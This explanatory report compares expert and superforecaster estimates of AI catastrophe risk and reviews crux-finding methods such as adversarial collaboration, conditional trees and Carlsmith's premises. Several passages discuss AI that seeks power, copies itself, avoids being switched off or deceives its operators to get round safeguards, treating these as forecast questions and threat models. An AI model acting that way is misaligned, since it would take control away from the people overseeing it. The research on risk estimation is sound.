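Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with risk directly. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

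| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% estimate that assumes rapid progress is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 with no assumption about the speed of progress. The tournament recruited more heavily from effective altruism, so the difference may be due more to who answered than to any change of opinion.

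The experts seem to expect rapid progress to raise the risk from AI but leave other risks about the same. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, AI accounts for about 30% of the total risk, which again leaves roughly 5% for other causes. Both 5% figures are approximate because they come from subtracting medians. Some panelists rejected the split, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

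The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the public. In the tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried about catastrophe than the AI experts, but their estimate here was slightly higher. An employer who asked only about "serious harm from AI" would get a misleading picture of where the two groups differ.

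### How much does speed explain?

If the median expert learned that progress had been rapid rather than slow, their odds of a catastrophe by 2100 would be more than five times as high. Their forecast of reported American cybercrime losses in 2031 would rise by only about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion.

Disagreement about speed may not be the reason people disagree about risk. Suppose all the experts accepted the medians of 2% for the slower scenario and 10% for the rapid one, considered only these two scenarios, and differed only in how likely they thought rapid progress was. Someone who gave it a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 2.8%, and someone who gave it 50% would put it at 6%. Even people who were certain of opposite scenarios would differ only by a factor of five. The AI experts in the tournament gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 that ranged from about one in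 a thousand to near certainty, a far wider range than different views of speed could produce in this way.

Two results from earlier sections agree with this. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts shrank by only about a sixth when forecasts assumed AGI by 2070, and timelines accounted for about 6% of the variance in safety leaders' risk estimates. The studies asked different people different questions, but all the results suggest that most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

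The direct test would be how far apart the panelists' estimates remain when they all assume the same speed. If speed were the main source of disagreement, the estimates should cluster tightly within each scenario. The institute's summary of the wave gives only medians for these estimates, which don't show how widely the estimates vary.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Asking candidates whether they expect smaller disasters to come first, and whether governments would act on them, may therefore reveal more than asking when they expect AGI.

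### Votes reported as probabilities

Combining the two scenarios into one estimate of risk would require the probability of each. The first version of the LEAP paper appeared to provide these probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A third, moderate scenario fell between them.

But instead of those probabilities, the institute had asked for the percentage of LEAP panelists who would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

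Suppose Dora is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will vote "rapid". Emil thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. The institute scores single-number answers by squared error, so both should answer 30%. Their answers would match even though Dora is sure that "rapid" won't win a majority and Emil thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. Half of the experts gave answers between 10% and 30%, but their views could differ much more than this fairly narrow range suggests.

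*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the probability of rapid progress and a prediction of how people would vote would differ even if everyone reasoned perfectly. It adds that many respondents probably misunderstood the question, which was long and complicated. If so, the results mix two kinds of answer. The public's average for "rapid" was 26%, higher than the experts', although the public expected less progress on most other questions. Confusion could explain the public's higher figure, since someone who split their answer evenly among three options would give each 33%.

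The institute asked about votes because it will be able to count them in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, whereas no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid". One of the paper's authors initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, but in late 2025 the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

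Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also objects that one of the institute's short summaries, a blog post about wave 5, left out nuance that the full report contained. Wave 5 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters to the panel and has a commercial interest in how people answer that question.

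## Opponents working together to find cruxes

The tournament's four months of debate in comment threads changed few minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute next tried a smaller and more intensive format. In April and May 2023 it paid 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed and what might change their minds. In this format, called an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would move each side.

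*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) also reports that few people changed their forecasts much. Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds.

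Even this movement may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which isn't clearly a more optimistic view. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without debating it, so it can't show how much the eight weeks of debate contributed.

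Other adversarial collaborations haven't reliably changed minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. These results might encourage an employer who wants a dissenter to keep disagreeing.

### Who took part

The institute recruited the skeptics from people in its own tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. They had also impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people it expected to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety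 researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

Recruiting by belief produces a clear contrast but leaves out people in the middle, including anyone near the 5% median of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so the study can't show why one typical machine-learning researcher answers 2% and another 10%. The skeptics had also just spent four months in a tournament full of arguments about AI risk and still answered below 1%, so the institute had partly selected them for being hard to persuade. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so a difference between the groups could come from their beliefs about AI or from their habits as forecasters.

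### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organise their results around four possible reasons for the disagreement. One is that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other, as some critics of the tournament suspected.

The new study gave them much more opportunity. Skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

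At the end, everyone wrote down what they considered the best arguments on both sides. The two groups' lists matched well. Both groups named the shortage of real-world evidence as a reason to expect low risk, along with arguments familiar from the tournament, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. They named rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless as reasons to expect high risk. The skeptics also listed an argument that the concerned group rarely made, that even an unlikely danger deserves caution if it is large enough.

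Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right. A person can list an opponent's arguments correctly without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A harder test would be whether concerned readers could tell a skeptic's summary of the case for concern from a believer's. The preparation was also lopsided, because the skeptics got the extra reading and the sessions with specialists.

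### Scoring a crux for one person

The two sides may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree much more once they know what has happened. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. Almost all were about events by 2030.

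For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The institute calculated what their estimate should be if it didn't happen, using the rule from section 1 that the two possible future estimates must average out to the present one.

It then gave each question two scores. The *value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is sure of the answer and highest at 50%. For a probability $p$, the entropy is

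$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Let $u$ be a person's present estimate of the risk, $c$ the chance they give the event, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ their estimates of the risk if it does and doesn't happen. The scores that Rosenberg and colleagues publish match the expected fall in entropy:

$$\text{value of information}=H(u)-\left[c\,H(u_1)+(1-c)\,H(u_0)\right]$$

In one example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event is 20% likely. Their estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Their uncertainty, measured as entropy with logarithms to base 2, is 0.811 now and would be 0.335 if the event happened and 0.878 if it didn't. The average of the last two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.769, so the person expects learning whether the event happens to reduce their uncertainty by 0.042. Learning whether the catastrophe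 will happen would remove all 0.811, so the question about the event is worth about 5% as much.

That percentage can be used to compare people whose uncertainty differs. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has an entropy of only 0.011, so even the oracle could tell them very little in absolute terms. Their low estimate also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. They can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

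### Scoring a crux for two people

A question can be very informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The second score, the *value of discrimination*, therefore measures how much closer together the answer would bring them. Its measure of disagreement asks how much each person would gain, in forecasting accuracy, by switching to the other's estimate if the other is right. Adding the two gains gives

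$$D(p,q)=(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

which is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. The score is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer is known. A positive score means that the pair should end up closer together, and a negative score that they should end up further apart.

The institute calculated this for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when running "in the wild". Evidence of only one or two of these abilities wouldn't count.

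The middle pair on this question were Blake, a skeptic who put the chance of a "yes" at 15%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 31.5% (both names are aliases).

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

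To average the last two rows, the institute needs a single probability for a "yes", so it takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22%. The disagreement then falls by 5.35% on average, which the institute describes as a gap of 22.7 points narrowing to 21.48. It seems to get 21.48 by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7, so the gap would narrow by about one point either way.

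The average also hides a difference between what Yael and Blake expect. Using Yael's 31.5% probability for the event, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake barely moves whatever happens. Using Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The predicted narrowing therefore comes from Blake's view that the event is less likely than Yael thinks. If Blake is right, Yael will probably have to lower their estimate of the risk.

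The same was true of the two groups' medians. If testers found the abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance of that finding. Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned people lowering their estimates a little if testers haven't found the abilities by 2030.

### Each side would learn from different events

If short-term expectations explained the disagreement, the scores would be far higher. In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning in 2030 whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. No real question would remove nearly as much for the typical pair.

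The table gives the group medians for five of the most informative questions. The groups started from medians of 25% and 0.10%. The last column shows each question's value as a share of the oracle's.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / skeptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Share of the oracle's value (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
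| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |

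Each group's best question is about whether people like themselves will change their minds. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their estimates if those researchers became less worried. One explained that the researchers think very differently, so a skeptic who isn't convinced by their arguments now shouldn't be convinced by their change of mind either. The answer to this question would also probably widen the gap between the two sides. In the middle pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't, while the skeptic's estimate would stay the same either way. Both participants think the researchers are more likely to stay worried.

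The table's third row shows how a median can hide disagreement within a group. The concerned group's median P(doom) would stay at 25% after a finding of dangerous abilities. Some participants would become more worried because powerful AI would seem closer. Others would be reassured because testers had caught the abilities in time, or because they expected governments to react. Two people can therefore agree on P(doom) and on how likely an event is, but draw opposite conclusions if it happens.

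The institute also reports results for each person's single best question, which look more impressive. That question was worth 5.3% of the oracle's answer for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. These figures are probably too high, because when someone gives quick and somewhat noisy answers to more than thirty questions, the highest score is usually inflated by chance error.

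Questions on some popular subjects scored zero for the median person in both groups. They covered annual American economic growth of 4% up to 2030, a sharp split between Democrats and Republicans over AI, and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. The wording was sometimes the reason. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of it also scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another thought the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

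### Progress since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so it is too early to record a "no" on them. But AI has already advanced faster than some of the expectations participants brought from the tournament. It reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had expected in 2035 and its experts in 2030.

Progress of this kind probably did little to settle the dispute, because the participants had said in advance that it wouldn't. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The median concerned participant would put it at 20%, compared with 23.75% if AI didn't. The skeptics about risk were not more skeptical about AI's abilities in mathematics or coding. They gave AI a higher chance of solving such problems by 2030 than the concerned group did (20% versus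 10%), and the two groups gave similar chances of a milestone in AI coding (70% and 65%).

The scores are also getting old, because they depend on what people in spring 2023 thought likely and how they imagined reacting. Anyone who wants to use these cruxes now should ask for new probabilities first.

### Different expectations for the long run

A third possible reason is that the two sides expect different things later in the century and beyond. Both think powerful AI will probably exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI will by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

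The two groups disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics saying never. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while businesses adopt the technology. They also gave a 20% chance that people develop powerful AI but never deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. Some of the 405-year gap may come from different interpretations of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people willingly followed trustworthy AI advisers, or gradually turned into artificial intelligences themselves.

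When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the two groups came close to agreeing, at 40% and 30% (Section 1). Their answers for separate periods help to show why.

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The groups began 5.8 apart in log-odds on the narrow definition of catastrophe before 2100. They are 1.9 apart on the wider set of disasters by the same date, and 0.4 apart when the deadline is extended by about nine centuries. So most of the convergence comes from the wider definition and the rest from the longer deadline. The exact split is uncertain because these are medians of separate answers. The skeptics' medians for a disaster in each of the three periods add up to about 40%, although their median for no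 disaster is 70%.

This supports the complaint that the study's main question was too narrow. But the possibility of a few survivors doesn't fully explain the skeptics' low estimates. Their median probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was still 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group. The two sides came closest on bad outcomes that leave most people alive. The skeptics gave a 4% probability that people will misuse AI in a way that makes life much worse by 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2%.

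The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause extinction on purpose. The median concerned participant gave this a 12% chance, and the median skeptic 0.02%. Concerned participants thought that a sufficiently capable AI would probably develop goals that involve killing people or make their deaths acceptable. Skeptics thought such goals were possible but saw no reason to consider them more likely than many harmless ones. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but no society has ever tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. This argument is weaker against extinction as a side effect, which the concerned group also feared, because humans have wiped out many species without meaning to.

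### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to differences that go beyond AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

The two groups also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. Skeptics said that extinction by 2100 is improbable because it requires a long series of uncertain events. Yael replied that survival requires a long series too. If five independent events each have a 50% chance, the probability that all five happen is about 3%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 3% if catastrophe requires all five, but about 97% if safety does. So people who agree on how uncertain each step is can still end up at opposite extremes, depending on which outcome they treat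 as the default.

The skeptics chose cruxes that fit their distrust of long theoretical arguments. They would change their estimates of the risk if an AI interfered in an election or if developers had to shut one down for seeking power. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the median skeptic's.

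Personality might also play a part. The institute noticed that skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answer emails, and some early readers guessed that concerned people might be more open to new experiences. Nobody tested either idea, and superforecasters may tend to meet deadlines and answer emails regardless of their views on AI.

The study had only 22 participants, so it can describe these differences in reasoning but not establish how common they are. When the Forecasting Research Institute allowed for chance in its own analysis, only a few questions kept their high rank. It has published the individual forecasts, under aliases, and the code that calculates the scores in its *adversarial-collab* repository, so others can try different formulas.

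### Asking experts for better questions

The collaboration produced its cruxes through debate between opponents. In a separate project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute individually interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes these interviews.

The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction by AI before 2100, using the tournament's definition. The interviewer then asked for events that would change this probability substantially and that the person thought at least 10% likely. That likelihood could be conditional on an earlier event, so the answers formed a branching tree. An expert might say that a failure to align advanced AI matters most if developers have already had to shut down a system for seeking power.

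The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information. For comparison, the same forecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. The best question was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and the response will be ineffectual, which scored 6.3% of the oracle's value. The second best, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems will do something like freeze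 the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep 5% of its voters out of a national election. The best popular question, about success in aligning highly advanced AI, scored 0.28%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, whose users choose questions because the outcomes interest them, whether or not the answers would change their view of extinction. The scores are also averages over eight people, so a question would score 5% if one forecaster gave it 40% of the oracle's value and the other seven gave it nothing. Comparing the 6.3% average with the collaboration's medians of 1% or 2% therefore doesn't prove that interviews find better cruxes than debates do.

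Different experts had answered different questions, so the researchers had to make their answers comparable. For each event, they calculated the factor by which it would change an expert's estimate (two for an expert who would go from 10% to 20%). They then averaged the factors for each event and multiplied the experts' overall average risk of 17% by the result, so an average factor of two would give 34%. This method assumes that an event has the same proportional effect on everyone, which the collaboration suggests is often false.

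Experts and superforecasters both found questions about concrete harm informative, but experts put more weight on whether researchers succeed in aligning AI. The collaboration found a similar pattern, with the same ambiguity, since all the experts in this part of the study were highly concerned and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical. McCaslin and colleagues say the forecasts were unusually difficult and often made very quickly, and that conducting more than 20 interviews and carefully wording 75 questions took a lot of work. They suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each.

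Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative indicators, the risk of extinction from AI, and how each indicator's outcome would change that risk.

A list of conditional questions still doesn't show how the events are related. The institute never asked the opponents what they would think if several surprising things happened at once, although testers would probably also find dangerous abilities in a world where AI writes and releases its own software. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who do this with the same chain of events can see at which step their probabilities differ, or find that one of them would never have broken the problem into those steps.

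## Maps of the arguments

Two people who want to find the step in an argument where they disagree need the same list of steps. Some researchers have provided one by diagramming the disputed questions. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, split the case for concern into premises and gave each a probability. More recently, a group of organisation scholars has used language models to extract the steps from public statements.

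### From a belief to a kind of work

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of questions on which alignment researchers disagreed. Each question is in a box, and arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead to further questions, to ways AI could go wrong and to approaches to research. The arrows represent evidence, not logical proof, so a person can accept one box and reject the next without contradiction.

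An employer would mostly care about the paths that lead to a particular kind of work. One starts with the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues goals in new situations and acquires power and resources. The main alternative is a broad collection of specialised AI services, none with long-term goals of its own.

People who expect an agent then have to decide whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to see coming. Cottier and Shah think the answer depends heavily on whether the AI is an agent, because an agent could look for a way around each safeguard and might have a reason to deceive its operators. Anyone who thinks it would be that hard can't rely on trial and error. They will want something close to a proof that the system is aligned, and will probably favor theoretical research into what intelligence and goals are. People who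 expect a collection of services can hope to notice and correct problems as they appear, which makes experiments on existing systems more attractive.

Inferring people's beliefs from the research they choose is less reliable. Some people choose theory because they doubt that current machine-learning methods will lead to AGI, which would make much of the work on today's systems irrelevant. An employer who hired a theorist to add someone who expects a deceptive agent could easily get one of these people instead. One of the diagram's makers wrote in the online discussion that they hadn't designed it to guide what people work on, though it could be used that way.

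Cottier and Shah chose questions that interested them and concerned AI systems working against humans. They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within AI safety, such as *orthogonality*, the idea that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. That keeps the diagram readable for people in the field, but someone who puts the risk at 1% may well reject one of the omitted premises.

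One reader pointed out that the diagram also has no box for deliberate misuse, for timelines, or for whether AI developers will be careful without being forced to. Another started turning it into a numerical model in 2021 and found arrows missing, such as one between the hypothesis that machine learning will scale up to AGI and a future containing many powerful AIs. Other researchers could have read the same debates and drawn a noticeably different diagram.

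*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model that grew out of this diagram. The project's members reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built a first version in software that accepts probabilities. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of each box depends on the boxes that lead into it. If $A$ is "the first AGI is an agent" and $B$ is "a catastrophic failure would be hard to see coming", then

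$$P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)+P(B\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Someone who gives $A$ a 40% chance, and gives $B$ a 70% chance if $A$ is true and 10% if it isn't, should give $B$ a 34% chance overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1). A colleague with the same conditional estimates who gives $A$ a 90% chance should give $B$ 64%. The model would show that they disagree only about $A$.

A yes-or-no box with $k$ yes-or-no boxes leading into it requires $2^k$ conditional probabilities, so a box with five inputs requires 32. Few people could give 32 considered answers for one box, let alone all the answers a whole diagram needs.

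### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith needed far fewer numbers because he followed a single route to disaster. As the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk* explains, his 2021 report splits the route into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Every probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the total is

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times p_3\times p_4\times p_5\times p_6$$

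The table gives his premises in shortened form, all with a deadline of 2070, beside the answers of two invented people.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Farah | Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible to build | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 90% | 15% |
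| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very costly results | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** |

Farah thinks such AI is probably more than half a century away but would be extremely dangerous. Greta expects it soon and thinks making it safe will be fairly easy. Their answers would look identical in a survey that measured only P(doom).

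Farah's and Greta's estimates look identical now, but new evidence would change them by different amounts. If somebody built such a system next year, the first premise would become certain. Farah's estimate would rise to 49%, while Greta's would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%. If researchers instead found strong evidence that alignment is hard, and Greta raised her third answer from 15% to 90%, her estimate would rise to 31%. Farah already believes alignment is hard, so her estimate would not change.

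The same arithmetic can divide up a disagreement between people whose totals differ. Because the premises multiply, the logarithm of the ratio between two people's totals is the sum of the logarithms of the ratios at each step:

$$\ln\frac{P_F}{P_G}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\ln\frac{p_{F,i}}{p_{G,i}}$$

For Farah and Greta, the first premise contributes −2.25, the third +1.79, and the fourth and fifth about +0.21 each. These disagreements almost cancel, adding up to roughly −0.04. An employer could use the separate terms, but not the totals, to see which assumptions a candidate would bring to a team.

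Open Philanthropy asked outside readers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, to give their own probabilities and main objections. Twenty-one superforecasters later answered a very similar survey. Since everyone answered the same questions, readers can compare any two people's answers premise by premise.

### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate of the risk of an existential disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070 "highly-unstable", and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that 5% meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen, which they thought was far too confident.

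One possible cause is the multiplication. People are reluctant to call an uncertain step 95% likely, and small amounts of caution accumulate. If six steps each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 80% gets 26%. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The error is larger if people forget to assume the earlier premises when estimating a later one. If the first four are true, a good deal has already gone wrong, which should usually raise the estimate for the fifth.

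Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that questions about this bias are legitimate, but that leaving a claim undivided is also risky, because people may not notice how many things must be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in versions that start from safety and from catastrophe. If these versions produce widely different answers, the format is affecting the estimate. The disagreement between Yael and the skeptics in section 6 showed that the choice of default can matter a great deal.

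Using fewer premises doesn't help with disasters that the premises don't cover. Carlsmith thought other kinds of power-seeking by AI might add a percentage point or two to the risk. But someone who mainly fears a dictator with obedient machines can't express that fear in their answers. They could give the third premise a very low probability and look like an optimist.

The bias is a bigger problem for the total than for comparisons between people. If everyone lowers their probability for a premise by the same proportion, the ratio between their answers stays the same. So the list is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

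### Parsing podcasts

Both of these methods start with an expert deciding which steps matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) instead tried to extract the steps from what people said in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often last two or three hours. The September 2026 revision of the paper covers 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models first summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then list the guest's conclusions and the premises that support them, including unstated premises that the argument seems to need. A third model compares the two results and makes the final choice. The models label each premise as one of five types:

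- factual, about what is or was the case;
- forecast, about what will happen;
- causal, about what leads to what;
- evaluative, about what is good or bad;
- definitional, about what a word covers.

The collection contains 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same guest. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, meaning that one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. For these pairs, they searched for the premises that clash. A clash counts as a *root* if settling another clash wouldn't make it disappear.

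Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who were at opposite ends of the range in section 1, disagree on seven points. Their three root disagreements are about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of finding countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether better AI is automatically safer, follow from the disagreement about gradual progress.

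The next table covers all pairs on existential risk in which the models found a clash. If people were equally likely to disagree about every premise, the two columns would match.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as *design* against *emergence*. Optimists tend to see AI as an artifact that its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. This resembles the tool and agent worldviews that Field found with a questionnaire. The models grouped the arguments, but the researchers matched the two sides themselves, so the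 opposition is partly their interpretation. It doesn't seem to depend on the exact labels, since an earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* describes the same opposition with only four types of premise and no separate one for forecasts.

### How far to trust the labels

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 summaries themselves, then judging whether the models' version was satisfactory. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning and found that the models had missed some arguments. By June 2026, after changes to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and neither found anything invented.

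This is a fairly lenient test. It is easier to approve a plausible answer than to produce one independently, and one student noted that the models had often put one of the student's conclusions among the premises for another. The students also worked from summaries written by language models, so they wouldn't have caught a mistake made between the interview and the summary. The second round reused the 30 summaries from the first after the system's makers had improved it, which may have inflated the second round's results.

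The check stopped before the steps that produce the main result. For those, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed:

- On whether two conclusions about existential risk contradict each other, all three models agreed in 86% of pairs. Three models that each said "yes" at random 82% of the time would agree in about 56%.
- Both of the models that worked independently found 74% of the clashes, and they agreed on the exact premises involved in 60%.
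- Where they found the same clash, they gave it the same type 85% of the time.

Both models found a given clash and gave it the same label only about 63% of the time. The excess of causal and forecast clashes is large enough that a fair amount of random error would not erase it, but models trained on similar text could also make the same mistakes.

The types overlap. For example, Yampolskiy's claim that an existential disaster allows no second chance appears in two of his three root clashes with LeCun. The models labelled one of those two causal and the other factual, though both are about whether people could recover from a failure.

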